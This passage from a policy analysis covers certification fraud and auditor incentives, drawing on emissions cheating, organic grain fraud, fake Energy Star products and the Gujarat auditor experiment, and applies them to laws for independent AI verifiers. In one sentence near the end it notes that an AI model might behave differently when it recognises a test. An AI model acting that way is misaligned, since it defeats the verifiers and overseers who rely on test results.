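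Volkswagen survived its emissions cheating and remained one of the largest carmakers, though it lost a great deal of money and some individuals lost their jobs or went to prison. It could pay because it was so big. A small manufacturer facing the same penalty per car might well have gone under, though it would also have had fewer cars to pay for. Governments also had reasons to keep Volkswagen alive, since it employs hundreds of thousands of people and the German state of Lower Saxony owns a fifth of its voting shares.

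It's harder to say whether the fraud paid. It surely didn't on the American cars alone, which cost the company up to $32,000 each. Across all 11 million cars, €30 billion comes to about €2,700 each. An honest design would probably have cost less than that in parts and lost sales, though the amount is uncertain. This comparison assumes that the company is caught. In 2008, an executive making the same decision could have pointed out that regulators rarely looked for such software and had never imposed a penalty of that size on a carmaker.

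### Cheats that nobody has caught

Scandals are a poor sample of cheating because they include only the cases that were caught. Volkswagen was caught because a research group with a small budget happened to choose its cars for a study meant to show how clean American diesels were. Thiruvengadam (2019), one of the engineers, said in a talk that "serendipity played a major role". If the team had tested three cars like the third one, which was not a Volkswagen, the cheating software might have run for years longer.

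We cannot tell from the known cases what kind of firm cheats. Outsiders have more reason to examine cars from famous firms such as Volkswagen and Toyota than those from a minor brand. A firm that cheats a little is also harder to expose than one whose cars emit 35 times the limit. If careful-looking firms with modest frauds are still selling cars undetected, the known cheats will be larger, bolder and unluckier than cheats in general. The ICCT (2020) still listed unidentified defeat devices among the things regulators didn't know about American cars.

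Regulators have since changed how they check emissions. A week after the Volkswagen notice, the EPA announced that it would add screening for defeat devices to its checks. Europe brought in road tests with portable instruments from 2017, though it had planned them before the scandal. When the ICCT (2014) compiled road measurements of 15 diesel cars, nearly all the European data came from members of the group advising the European Commission on those tests. Since 2020 the Commission has also been able to check cars itself and fine a manufacturer up to €30,000 for each car that breaks the rules.

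Unannounced checks on randomly chosen cars would raise the chance of catching a cheat. They would also show how common cheating is, which can't be learned from scandals alone, and how often firms that cheat get away with it.

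## Organic labels: inspection records, fraud cases and a stricter rule

Organic farming has a fuller record of rule-breaking than the car industry because inspectors visit every certified farm at least once a year and write down small breaches as well as large ones.

The organic record is mainly evidence about lenient third-party certification, because farms in the United States and the European Union choose and pay a government-approved certifier. American farms with organic sales of $5,000 a year or less may call their produce organic without a certificate, but they can't use the official seal, and other firms can't use their crops as organic ingredients.

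Organic rules concern how a farmer grows a crop. A laboratory can sometimes find traces of a banned pesticide in corn, but buyers can't tell whether the corn is organic, even after using it. Economists call such products credence goods. Someone who buys a bad used car finds out when it breaks down and can warn others about the dealer, but a farmer who feeds mislabelled corn to hens gets the same eggs as before and has no reason to suspect fraud. Reputation therefore gives sellers little incentive to be honest.

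### Randy Constant's grain

From 2010 to 2017 Randy Constant, a Missouri farmer and grain broker, told customers that his grain came from his certified organic fields in Missouri and Nebraska. He had bought some of it from growers who did not farm organically, sprayed some of the certified fields with banned chemicals, and mixed organic grain with ordinary grain. His sales came to at least $142 million, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Field of Schemes Fraud Results in Over a Decade in Federal Prison* (2019), and over 90% of the 11.5 million bushels were falsely labelled. In 2016 he sold the equivalent of 7% of the comparable organic corn grown in the United States and 8% of the organic soybeans. Most of the grain fed chickens and cattle, so other farmers sold meat as organic when it wasn't.

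Constant passed his annual inspections partly by mixing some genuine organic grain into the false, a trick that food-fraud researchers call salting. The Counter's *In the largest prosecution of organic fraud in U.S. history* (2019) reports that inspectors usually gave days or weeks of notice, rarely tested grain for pesticides, and often worked for certifiers that the farmers had hired. An inspector who looked only at the fields might have found little wrong, but Constant sold far more organic grain than his fields could produce, which was the clearest sign of fraud.

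The US Department of Agriculture had received a warning about Constant's firm in 2007. A customer in California had a laboratory test a railcar of the firm's soybeans, and one sample was as much as 20% genetically modified, which organic rules forbid. She lost $100,000. Her certifier complained to the department, but she never heard from it, according to The Organic & Non-GMO Report's *Company implicated in organic grain fraud connected to similar incident in 2007*. The firm denied fault.

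Competitors' reports prompted the investigation that finally caught him, according to Mark Kastel of the Cornucopia Institute, a campaign group that helped the prosecutors. The competitors knew what organic corn costs to grow and thought his prices were too low. Honest rivals can therefore raise the chance of exposure (p in the small economic model), but mostly when the cheat undercuts them. A cheat who charged the full organic price would have made more money on each bushel and attracted less attention.

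In August 2019 a judge sentenced Constant to 122 months in prison and ordered him to forfeit more than $120 million. Three Nebraska farmers who had supplied him received between 3 and 24 months. Their lawyer said they had "convinced themselves to look the other way" and felt less guilty because they weren't the ones misleading customers. That resembles the gradual drift Barkett and colleagues describe, but a defence lawyer has reasons to put it that way, and all three farmers admitted they had known buyers were being deceived.

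Revoking a fraudulent business's certificate may achieve little if the market doesn't require one. USDA's *National Organic Program (NOP); Strengthening Organic Enforcement* (2023) describes a $71 million fraud case in South Dakota. USDA revoked the certificates of the businesses involved, but the people behind them set up new brokerages. Brokers did not need certificates at the time, so the fraud continued.

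### The imported grain of 2017

In May 2017 the Washington Post traced 36 million pounds of soybeans from Ukraine through Turkey to California. They left as ordinary beans, fumigated with a pesticide, and arrived with organic papers that raised their value by about $4 million, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *Massive Imports Of Corn And Soybeans Belie "Organic" Label* (2017). That is roughly $245 a tonne. Prosecutors later charged two Dubai companies and three people in Turkey over a scheme of this kind. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Multinational Corporation and Several Individuals Charged* summarises the indictment, which alleges that the defendants paid $423 a tonne for ordinary Ukrainian soybeans in late 2015. At that price, an extra $245 a tonne would have raised the value of the beans by more than half.

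According to USDA, three shipments of corn and soybeans, each weighing 36 to 46 million pounds, came from growers who had no organic certificate. About 21 million pounds of one shipment had already been distributed, mostly to organic livestock farms, by the time the fraud was discovered.

Turkey's exports of organic corn rose from 15,000 tonnes in 2014 to 399,000 in 2016, according to DTN's *Organic Import Fraud* (2017), and that increase alone might have raised suspicion. John Bobbe, who ran a marketing organisation for organic grain farmers, gave USDA the names of suspicious ships in September 2016. He told Modern Farmer (2018) that officials said it was too late to investigate.

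### What honest growers lost

Prosecutors in the Constant case said the fraud had flooded the market and disadvantaged honest farmers, but gave no figure. The Cornucopia Institute's *Impostor Imports* (2017) made the same complaint about the Turkish shipments, also without an estimate.

As a rough illustration, assume that 7% more corn on the market lowers the price by 7%. An honest farmer who would have sold $300,000 of organic corn then loses $21,000 of profit, because the cost of growing it stays the same. The real loss could be larger or smaller, depending on how buyers and importers respond to the price.

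USDA estimates that fraud affects 2% of organic products sold in the United States, and that buyers pay $109 million a year in organic premiums for them. The 2% comes from studies of food fraud in general, so it is little more than a guess about organic food. The $109 million measures what buyers overpay, not what honest growers lose. USDA notes that some honest firms may gain from fraud without knowing it. An organic egg producer who bought Constant's cheap feed may have been one of them.

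These cases are good evidence that fraudulent sellers take business from honest ones, the first step in selection by survival. They don't show whether any honest grower closed as a result.

### Which farms inspectors catch

European researchers have studied ordinary inspection results, which include many breaches too small to reach a court. Gambelli, Solfanelli and colleagues (2014), in *Non-compliance in organic farming*, compared certifiers' records from Italy and Germany, which apply the same EU rules through rather different systems. They identified slight breaches and larger acreage as risk factors. Zorn et al. (2012) analysed sanctions from 2007 to 2009 and found them more likely on larger farms, farms newer to certification, and farms that processed food or kept cattle. Farms with earlier sanctions were also more likely to be sanctioned.

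Some of these farms may be no more careless than others. A large farm with cattle and its own dairy has more rules to follow, and newcomers may not know the rules yet. Repeat offenders are better evidence that some farms are persistently careless, although an inspector who knows about an earlier breach may check more thoroughly. Inspection records may also miss skilled fraudsters.

Certifiers seem to differ in strictness too. Alexander Zorn's thesis, *Economic analysis of organic certification systems*, uses official German data from 2006 to 2008 and finds significant differences in how many severe sanctions private certifiers imposed. A certifier that imposes few may be lenient, or its farms may break fewer rules. Zorn, Lippert and Dabbert (2014), in *Organic controls in Germany*, tried to separate these explanations by pooling the records of five certifiers and estimating first how a farm's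 characteristics affect its risk, then the effect of the certifier.

If certifiers do differ in strictness, careless farms have a reason to choose the lenient ones, and strict certifiers may lose customers, as strict garages did in New York. Zorn, Lippert and Dabbert (2012) argue in *Supervising a system of approved private control bodies for certification* that governments must supervise certifiers to prevent this kind of adverse selection.

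### What the new American rule added

After the grain frauds, Congress told USDA to tighten its rules. The result, Strengthening Organic Enforcement, became final in January 2023, and firms had to comply by 19 March 2024. Its main additions were:

- Most brokers, traders and importers of organic products now need a certificate, which closes the gap that the South Dakota group used.
- Every organic import needs an import certificate, which records where the goods came from and how much there is.
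- Certifiers must inspect at least 5% of their farms and firms each year without notice.
- At each annual inspection, the inspector must compare the quantity of organic goods a firm grew or bought with the quantity it sold, and trace some goods back to the previous certified firm.
- Certified firms must have a plan for preventing fraud.

The quantity check probably matters most for a fraud like Constant's. A farm with 100 organic acres that sells 40,000 bushels of corn must be selling someone else's grain, because no ordinary field yields 400 bushels an acre. Mixing in genuine grain doesn't help the seller pass this test. Surprise visits add less, because if a certifier picked 5% of its farms at random each year, a farm that cheated for seven years would have only about a 30% chance of being visited.

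USDA expected the rule to cost about $19 million a year, including costs to foreign firms. Most of the American share, about $8 million of $10.5 million, would fall on some 2,000 brokers and traders that had not needed certificates before. American firms that were already certified would pay about $1.5 million a year in total. The department predicted that no type of business would spend more than 1% of its revenue on the rule and that small businesses would not suffer.

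USDA estimated the rule's first-year benefit at $27 million. It assumed the rule would halve the $109 million of fraud, then halved the result again because some of it was not a loss to society as a whole. USDA did not base either halving on a measurement.

### What farmers say it cost them

Farmers' own reports are less reassuring. Carolyn Dimitri, an economist at New York University, surveyed 188 certified organic farmers for a farmers' association, and 37% said staying certified had become harder. Hearden reports in *USDA seeks to ease organic certification process, costs* that higher fees had hit smaller producers hardest. The survey covered only farmers who were still certified, so it left out anyone who had already given up certification.

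Certifiers raised their fees to pay for the extra inspections and training, according to The Organic & Non-GMO Report's *Organic farmers, certifiers express concerns about USDA Strengthening Organic Enforcement rule*. The certifier Oregon Tilth complained that the rule had increased the burden on every operation, however low its risk. Some farmers also had to find a new certifier when New Hampshire closed its state programme for fruit and vegetable farms in February 2024, a month before the rule's deadline. One grower told Valley News (2024) that farms there had been willing to pay more to keep the programme.

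In the small model, quantity checks and import certificates raised p, while paperwork and fees raised the declaration cost D, which is a larger share of sales for smaller farms. An extra $1,000 a year is 0.1% of sales for a farm that sells $1 million, and 2.5% for one that sells $40,000. USDA appears to have accepted part of the criticism. In 2026 it approved a standard form for the plan that every certified farm must write, which should lower D without making fraud easier to hide.

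### Farms that gave up their certificates

From 2024 to 2025, 2,825 American operations voluntarily surrendered their organic certificates and 3,539 new ones gained them, according to the National Organic Coalition's *Why Are We Losing Organic Farms?*. The number of crop farms fell by 153, while the number of handlers, a category that includes brokers and traders, rose by 916, probably in large part because the rule required them to get certificates.

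The farms that left averaged 355 acres, compared with 203 for the newcomers. It doesn't seem that mainly the smallest farms left, but a few very large ones could have raised the average. Idaho alone lost nearly 92,000 certified acres, more than twice the net loss for the whole country. A fairer test would compare the farms that left with those that stayed.

Three certifiers reported why farms had left. Between 40% and 50% had stopped farming organically, 30% had gone out of business, 8% blamed the cost of certification and 3% the paperwork. If those shares held nationally, cost and paperwork would account for about 310 of the 2,825 departures. But Acres U.S.A., reporting on the same presentation, said that 20% to 25% gave no reason. The largest category doesn't explain why farmers left either, since some may have stopped farming organically because they were tired of inspections.

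Organic farming was already in trouble before the rule, so the timing doesn't settle the matter. Certified acreage fell by almost 11% between 2019 and 2021, according to Fortune's *After an early boom organic farming is falling* (2025). In USDA's 2022 survey, before the rule existed, 55% of respondents named paperwork, certification costs or other regulatory problems, according to the Organic Trade Association.

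The government also did not pay out its 2025 refunds of certification fees on time, according to The Organic & Non-GMO Report's *Organic Certification Cost‑Share Delays*. The refunds normally cover up to 75% of fees, with a limit of $750 for each type of certificate. *Letter to USDA Urging Release of NOCCSP Funds* (2026), from Senator Welch's office, reports that the programme paid more than 10,000 operations about $700 each in 2023. For a small farm, losing that refund could easily matter as much as the new rule.

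The rule is a weak natural experiment because it applied to the whole country on the same day, leaving no similar group of American farms without it. Other things also changed at around the same time.

### Groups of small growers

Many small growers of coffee, cocoa and spices can't afford a certificate each, so they share one. The group checks its own members every year, and an outside inspector revisits a sample of them. This is the closest organic farming comes to self-certification on a large scale.

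The American rule and the EU's new organic regulation, which has applied fully to growers outside Europe since 2025, both require such groups to run a formal system of internal checks. They require different amounts of outside checking. The EU requires inspectors to revisit at least 5% of members a year. The American minimum is 1.4 times the square root of the number of members or 2% of members, whichever is greater. In a group of 400 growers, inspectors must visit at least 20 under the EU rule and 28 under the American one. In a group of 2,000, the minimums are 100 and 63 respectively.

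The EU also requires each group to be a legal entity with no more than 2,000 members, all of them small farmers. Smaller groups may be easier to supervise, but a cooperative of 10,000 growers, honest or dishonest, has to split into at least five organisations, each with its own paperwork.

### Telling dishonest leavers from honest ones

Two earlier crackdowns by USDA also ended with many operations leaving.

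| Event | Operations that left | Why they may have been dishonest | What else could explain it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Closer checks on grain from the Black Sea region, 2018–2019 | At least 180 (60%) | USDA compared each farm's sales with what its land could yield | Some may have failed on records alone |
| USDA stops accepting certifiers approved by India's government, 2021–2022 | 2,552 (63%) | USDA audits had found India's controls too weak | Farms had 18 months to find and pay a new certifier |
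| Strengthening Organic Enforcement, 2024–2025 | 2,825 surrendered | Some surrenders settle cases against rule-breakers | Low prices, retirement, higher fees, the missing subsidy |

The Black Sea case is the most convincing evidence that stricter checks remove dishonest sellers. The region's share of the value of American organic grain and oilseed imports fell from 49% in 2016 to 21% in 2018. Some of that fall probably came before the checks, after newspaper reports in 2017 frightened buyers.

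The figures for India are harder to interpret. The number of certified operations fell by 63%, but the value of organic imports from India fell by only about 40%, so the operations that left probably sold less on average than those that stayed. They could have been small fraudulent operations, honest smallholders who couldn't afford the new certificate, or a mix of both. USDA writes only that the drop "may indicate" how much rule-breaking there had been.

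In the American figures, "surrendered" covers both operations that left by choice and rule-breakers that were pushed out. USDA's *Organic Insider* lists negotiated surrender among the ways the department removes rule-breakers from the market. In one case in USDA's *Settlement Agreements 2025* (2025), an Indian sugar cooperative gave up its certificate after problems with its records and with inspectors' access. Such cases may be few. In one campaign of checks on livestock farms, certifiers issued 134 notices of noncompliance and only two operations surrendered, according to USDA's *Spring 2025 NOP Update* (2025).

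Some dishonest sellers also remain. USDA received 755 complaints in 2025, and its officers stopped more than 21 tons of falsely labelled pea protein at a California port. In June 2026 two members of Congress introduced a bill that would require the department to test high-risk imports of organic animal feed. OEFFA (2026), an Ohio organic farming association, welcomed the bill as a way of protecting American growers.

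Public data therefore can't show whether the new rule drove out more careless farms than careful ones. Certifiers' files might, since they record each farm's past breaches, and researchers have analysed such records in the European studies. If the farms that left after March 2024 had cleaner histories than farms of the same size and type that stayed, the stricter rule would have driven out some of the scheme's more careful members.

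## Experiments and covert tests on the checkers

Inspection records don't easily show whether a certifier is lenient or its clients are honest. An investigator can test this by sending the certifier false claims, as US government officials did with an energy label. In India, economists went further and changed who chose and paid the checkers.

### Fifteen products that didn't exist

Energy Star is a label for appliances, computers and building materials that use less energy than similar products. The EPA started it in 1992. By 2009 the EPA ran the programme with the Department of Energy, and more than 40,000 models carried the label. The label was valuable to manufacturers because federal agencies generally had to buy products with it or a similar designation, and many other buyers could claim tax credits or rebates. For most kinds of product, manufacturers got the label by sending in their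 own energy figures.

In June 2009 investigators from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines federal programmes for Congress, began applying to Energy Star on behalf of four fictitious manufacturers. The firms consisted of websites, rented mailboxes and mobile phones, according to GAO's *Energy Star Program* (2010). Energy Star accepted all four as partners within two weeks and gave them access to its logos before they had any approved products. The investigators then submitted 20 fictitious products. Energy Star approved 15, rejected two and had not decided on the other three when the investigation ended.

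One of the 15 was a petrol-powered alarm clock the size of a small generator, described as "surprisingly quiet". Its energy figures were plausible, so an automated system let it through, and EPA officials said that probably nobody had read the description. An air cleaner was approved in 11 days, although the picture on its maker's website showed a space heater with a feather duster and fly strips attached. A computer monitor was approved in 30 minutes. When a dehumidifier appeared to be 20% more efficient than the best one on the list, staff asked whether the figure was right and accepted an email saying it was. Real companies later contacted two of the fake firms to buy their products.

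Energy Star required outside verification for only four of the 20 products, and the requirement was useful only when somebody checked with the tester. Staff rejected a ventilating fan because the institute named as its tester had never tested it, and a light bulb because it lacked certification from a designated laboratory. But they approved the air cleaner after the firm confirmed by email that it met a safety standard, without contacting the laboratory that set the standard. They never responded to the submission for a string of decorative lights, for which the investigators had supplied results from an invented laboratory.

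For most of these products, the chance that Energy Star would expose a false declaration before sale was close to zero. The test can't show how many real manufacturers lied, since GAO chose the products to probe the programme's controls and its fake firms had no reputation to lose. Officials replied that they also tested products bought from shops, and that competitors reported one another. GAO did not test these later checks, which sometimes work. For example, LG had to take the label off some refrigerators after competitors complained. However, the EPA tested only products with high sales, and official inspectors had found the checks weak at both agencies. The threat of prosecution was fairly weak too. Some forms warned applicants about the law against false statements but cited the wrong part of the legal code.

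According to Fox News' *Feds Approving Bogus Products as Energy Efficient, Investigation Finds*, the two agencies said that they had begun "enhanced testing" but that the public should keep its confidence in the label. The EPA had already published a plan in December 2009 to have independent laboratories test most kinds of product before approval. Wendt's *Energy Star Beefs Up Requirements and Enforcement* describes a wider overhaul of the programme's standards and certification after the investigation. Since 2011 manufacturers have needed a certificate from an independent body, based on tests in an EPA-recognised laboratory. Energy Star moved from self-certification to the usual form of third-party certification, in which the manufacturer chooses and pays the certifier.

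### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Under a scheme that the Indian state of Gujarat has run since 1996, each factory likely to pollute heavily hires a private auditor every year. The auditor visits three times, measures pollution in the waste water and chimney gases, and reports to the state regulator. The regulator, the auditors and the factories all agreed that the reports were unreliable, even though an auditor can lose its licence for false reports and may not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

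Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment. It covered all 473 plants in two industrial regions that had to submit these audits, most of them textile factories. The researchers left about half the plants under the old system. For the other half, which they picked at random, they made four changes:

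- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees (about $900), which covered the cost of the work and left a modest profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges remeasured a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning the plant, typically about ten days after the audit.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees for each audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

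To check how accurate the old audits were, the researchers also sent engineers to a sample of plants that still hired their own auditors. The auditors had reported that 93% of these plants met the limit for particles in chimney smoke, but the engineers found that 59% exceeded it. Auditors often reported a figure just below the limit, which would not attract attention. Many had probably never taken the measurements. Plants said they paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one cost around 40,000 at a typical textile factory.

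| | Plant hires the auditor | Auditor assigned and paid from the fund |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Particle readings that auditors put just under the limit (75–100% of it) | 73% | 39% |
| Particle readings that engineers found in that range | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants that auditors falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | about 5% |

False reports of compliance therefore fell by roughly 80%. About six months after the last audits, pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants with assigned auditors (a standard deviation measures how spread out the readings are). Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the reduction came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the limits hardly changed. The 0.21 estimate depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group, and capping the highest readings reduces it to between 0.11 and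 0.14.

An honest report exposed the dirtiest plants to the greatest risk of severe punishment. When the regulator's own inspections found a plant exceeding a limit by less than half, it imposed its severest penalties, such as a closure warning or disconnection from the electricity supply, in under 10% of cases. For plants at more than ten times the limit, the figure was over 70%. In the small economic model, the reform raised p, the chance of exposure, for every plant, but only plants that also faced a large penalty, F, had much reason to spend money on polluting less.

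### What the experiment can and cannot separate

Unlike the chemical companies in Responsible Care, the plants in Gujarat did not choose their group. The two halves should have had a similar mix of careful and careless owners, and their records before the experiment were similar. The later difference in pollution can therefore be attributed to the reform rather than the type of firm.

The auditors are a slightly harder case, because they volunteered for the new system. But in the second year 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both arrangements at once. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report that a reading met the standard when the researchers had assigned it than when the plant had hired it. The auditors who wrote false reports could evidently write truer ones when their income didn't depend on pleasing the plant. (For these firms alone, the comparison with the engineers'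 readings points the same way but is too imprecise to rule out chance.)

Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package, so they can't say how much each contributed. Two results hint that incentive pay and checks both mattered. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when pay began to depend on accuracy. Auditors whose readings the engineers had recently checked also became more accurate at plants outside the reform, perhaps because they realised that engineers might turn up there too. The researchers argue that the changes depend on each other. Higher pay without checks would enrich dishonest auditors, and checks without assigned auditors would leave plants free to look for a lenient auditor.

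The experiment provides no evidence on whether careful firms leave the market. It lasted two years, and the central fund paid for the audits, so the reform did not impose the full cost that a permanent one would. To study exit, researchers would have had to record how clean each plant was at the start, follow prices and sales, and see which plants closed over many years. In the final survey, the researchers reached 89% of plants with assigned auditors and 84% of the others. Most of the missing plants had closed, but the difference between the groups could easily be due to chance, and nobody checked whether the closed plants had been clean or dirty.

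The effect might also fade. Duflo and colleagues mention that over time the engineers might start colluding with the auditors they were checking. They roughly estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300, but warn that both figures rest on strong assumptions.

### Laws for independent verifiers of AI

Most plans for checking AI developers let them hire their own auditors, the arrangement that failed in Gujarat. The six companies in the White House accord, for example, will hire theirs. Several American legislatures have also considered licensing private bodies, called independent verification organisations, to assess AI models. The idea grew out of Clark and Hadfield's regulatory markets. *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, from the Institute for Law and AI, traces how the policy writer Dean Ball developed a version called private governance,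 which the nonprofit Fathom turned into a model bill.

Connecticut has gone furthest, with a pilot that will run from October 2027 to the end of March 2031 under the Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026). The state's consumer protection department may approve up to five verifiers, and developers can choose whether to use one. Each applicant proposes which harms it will cover, what level of risk is acceptable and how to measure it, and the department decides whether to approve the applicant. This gives verifiers a larger role than Fathom described when it welcomed the law. Fathom, which is funded by philanthropists and takes no money from companies, said the state sets the safety goals and verifiers check whether products meet them. Because verifiers propose their own standards, they could compete for customers by making those standards easier to meet, within the range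 the department accepts.

In return, the Connecticut law lets a verified developer present its verification as evidence in private suits over injury or property damage, if the harm falls within what the verifier checked. This gives the developer some help in court, because someone who sues for negligence generally has to show that the developer did not take reasonable care. Verification does not block the suit, and the state's attorney general can bring a case in which it doesn't count. A developer loses this benefit if it acted recklessly, misled the verifier about something important or failed to make corrections that the verifier required.

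The benefit could attract careless developers more than careful ones. Evidence for use in a lawsuit is most useful to companies that expect to be sued, and careless developers have more reason to expect that. They therefore have a stronger incentive to apply if they think they can pass. A strict verifier would turn them away, but the law doesn't say who must choose or pay the verifier, so by default the developer does both.

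The department can withdraw a verifier's approval if its checks prove ineffective or misleading, but the law doesn't require the department to retest any verified model, so it may learn of a bad verifier only after an accident. An evaluation of the pilot is due by the end of 2028, just 15 months after the start, and some verifiers may have checked very few models by then. The evaluation's criteria include industry participation and economic growth as well as the effectiveness of the standards.

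Other proposals differ mainly in what they offer developers:

- California's SB 813 would have protected developers from liability for harm if they met the standards of a private body accredited by the state's attorney general. It failed in the 2025–26 session.
- The FRONTIER Act, which members of both parties support and which reached the US House of Representatives in July 2026, would oblige the largest developers to retain licensed verifiers that also report to federal overseers.
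- Virginia has only commissioned a study, under Virginia General Assembly's *An Act to direct the Joint Commission on Technology and Science* (2026). According to BillTrack50, which follows state bills, the commission's report was due on 1 November 2026. A budget amendment, Virginia General Assembly's *Evaluate Framework for Independent Verification Organizations* (2026), provides $25,000 for the work.

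Full protection from liability, as in SB 813, could make a lenient regime more lenient, because it removes lawsuits from the penalty F unless the developer's deceit comes to light. In replies to readers of the newsletter Hyperdimensional, Ball argues that lawsuits are a weak incentive anyway, because a catastrophe would bankrupt most AI companies and firms tend to ignore risks too large for them to survive. Courts might also decide smaller cases badly and hold back useful technology. Ball suggests compromises, such as weaker protection above a certain level of harm, or making a company liable after the fact if the harm was bad enough for it to lose its certificate.

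### Should developers choose their own verifiers?

LawAI objects that developers under these schemes would typically select and pay the bodies that certify them. A verifier that insisted on high standards could then lose its customers to one that didn't, as strict garages did in New York. An opinion article in Fortune (2026) defends the FRONTIER Act by pointing out that Boeing doesn't decide alone whether a plane is safe and that public companies don't approve their own accounts. These are odd examples, since public companies pick and pay their auditors, and Boeing's own employees did much of the safety analysis for the 737 MAX.

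One of Ball's readers asked what would stop a careless private regulator from handing out certificates with minimal oversight. Ball replied that the state would supervise the verifiers and could withdraw a bad one's licence, which would strip legal protection from every company it had certified. Careful developers would therefore have a reason to avoid a lenient verifier, since its other clients' failures could lose them their own protection. But Ball concedes that the state would find this penalty very hard to use, so the harm would have to be serious. If one verifier served half of a small industry, officials might hesitate for longer than they should. The FTC took years to act against TRUSTe, and the penalty it imposed was far milder.

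Reputation may also keep verifiers honest. Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that even in Gujarat, auditors known for accuracy could charge more. They also think a few large audit firms have more to lose from a scandal than many small ones. But they add that even very concentrated audit markets in the United States haven't kept standards reliably high without government oversight.

There are three common replies to objections like LawAI's. The state may lack the skill to judge frontier models, which is the main reason for using private verifiers. Experts are scarce, so a government that tried to assign them might find few who were both qualified and independent. And developers hold the models and internal records, and may be more willing to open them to a verifier they trust.

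The argument about the state's skill supports using private experts, but not letting developers choose them. Gujarat's assigned auditors were private firms too, and many of them still worked for factories that had hired them directly. The argument about access is more serious. An auditor in Gujarat needed only sampling equipment and about three days a year at the plant, whereas an AI verifier may need to examine unreleased models and confidential decisions. A law could require developers to admit whichever verifier they are assigned, as the chemical distributors' association required of its members, but it would also have to address the risk of secrets leaking to competitors.

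The most difficult problem is the scarcity of verifiers. If only a handful of organisations can test the most advanced models, many of their staff will have worked at the companies concerned or will hope to. Assigning verifiers to companies doesn't remove that conflict of interest. This may be a reason to pay verifiers well from a common fund, so that more of them can stay independent.

In *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, Fathom argues that verification should be compulsory for catastrophic risks, such as biological weapons or loss of control over an AI system, and voluntary for ordinary harms to people and property. It adds that a competitive market suits voluntary verification better than compulsory verification, and leaves open whether there should be one verifier or many.

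### Making insurers or customers pay for the truth

LawAI would replace verifiers chosen by developers with compulsory liability insurance. An insurer that underestimates a developer's risk loses money, so it has a reason to assess risk carefully and charge careless developers more. In the small model, a higher premium would act like a larger and more certain penalty.

Insurers would first have to find out which developers were careless. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, argues that insurers can't see how their customers use AI or whether the safety controls they claim to have exist. It points out that the cyber insurance market took about 20 years to mature and never developed good ways of verifying such claims. Those customers are mostly businesses that use AI, so the comparison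 with a few large developers is imperfect. But Ball also reports that insurers are reluctant to cover AI, because nobody can put numbers on the risks. A reader replied that certifiers have the same problem, which is fair, though an insurer at least loses money when it misjudges a risk.

Insurers may therefore need verifiers more than they can replace them. Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026) reports that Miles Brundage, lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing*, launched a nonprofit institute in January 2026 to promote independent audits, and that he suggests insurers and investors might demand them. The institute's funders include charitable foundations and a company that underwrites AI risks, and it accepts donations from AI developers' employees below executive level.

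Brundage also expects large business customers to ask for audits, since they want to know whether the models they buy work as promised. That is a better motive than the New York drivers had, who wanted a false pass. But it gives customers little reason to care about harm to strangers, and those who depend on a model may be content not to know about such risks.

### A supervised body run partly by the industry

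American stockbrokers must follow the rules of the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that the industry funds and a government agency supervises. In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Mark proposes a similar body for AI. It could require safety work before a release, such as having outside experts try to make the model misbehave.

Each member company would have a seat on the board, alongside independent directors whom the supervising agency would have to approve. The companies would lend research and safety staff to the committees that write the audit rules, giving the body some of the knowledge that governments lack. Industry funding would let the body pay market salaries instead of government ones.

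Under this proposal, as in the Gujarat reform, no developer would pay its own examiner directly. If the body also assigned the examiners, a developer could not threaten to hire a different one. A common rule would also keep a careful developer from losing time to a rival that skipped the same tests.

The companies would, however, gain collective influence over the rules and the examiners' budget. With only a few members, each holding a seat, they could agree on a cheap standard. Mark replies that every scheme faces this risk, including the present one, in which technology companies lobby out of public view. An open process with a formal role for government might be better. Careful members would also have a reason to press for strict checks on careless ones, much as Randy Constant's competitors reported his suspiciously cheap corn. Much would depend on whether the independent directors outnumbered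 the companies and whether the agency could overrule the board. The proposal leaves many such details open.

### Copying Gujarat with a handful of developers

The central fund would be the easiest part to copy. A government could charge every large developer a levy and pay verifiers from it, so that no verifier's income depended on a favourable report. Setting the verifiers' fee would be harder, because nobody has a price list for examining an AI company like the list of standard sampling charges that the Gujarat researchers used. If the fee were too low, verifiers would skimp on the work.

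Random assignment of verifiers could be copied too, with changes. A verifier may need months to learn how a developer works, so switching every year would waste much of that effort. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where clients are complex, as in financial auditing. But a verifier may grow friendlier with its client over time, so a limit of a few years would make sense. With so few organisations involved, random assignment matters less than preventing developers from choosing or dismissing their verifiers.

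Rechecking might work better for some AI tests than it did for chimneys. A factory's smoke changes from day to day, but a developer can preserve an exact copy of a model, and a second team can run the same tests on it. The government institutes in Britain and the United States could do the rechecking, as Gujarat's engineering colleges did. With five or six developers to cover, they could recheck every report instead of one in five. Surprise visits would be less practical, because the second team would need the developer's help to get access. A model might also behave differently when it recognises a test, and both teams could then get the same wrong answer.

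Other parts of an audit can't be settled by measurement, as pollution levels can. For example, two verifiers may disagree about whether a company's managers take warnings seriously. This also limits pay for accuracy. A regulator could reward verifiers whose test results match the recheck, though it would need a fixed standard, since five verifiers are too few to rank into quarters. It couldn't reward them for correctly judging the chance of a catastrophe, because the answer may not be known for years, if ever.

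There are too few frontier developers to repeat the experiment on them. Suppose a government picked three of six developers at random and assigned their verifiers, and those three received honest reports while the other three received false ones. If three of the six would have received honest reports anyway, this result would occur by chance one time in 20. A trial would be more informative among the many smaller companies that build products on frontier models, although their verifiers would have an easier job.

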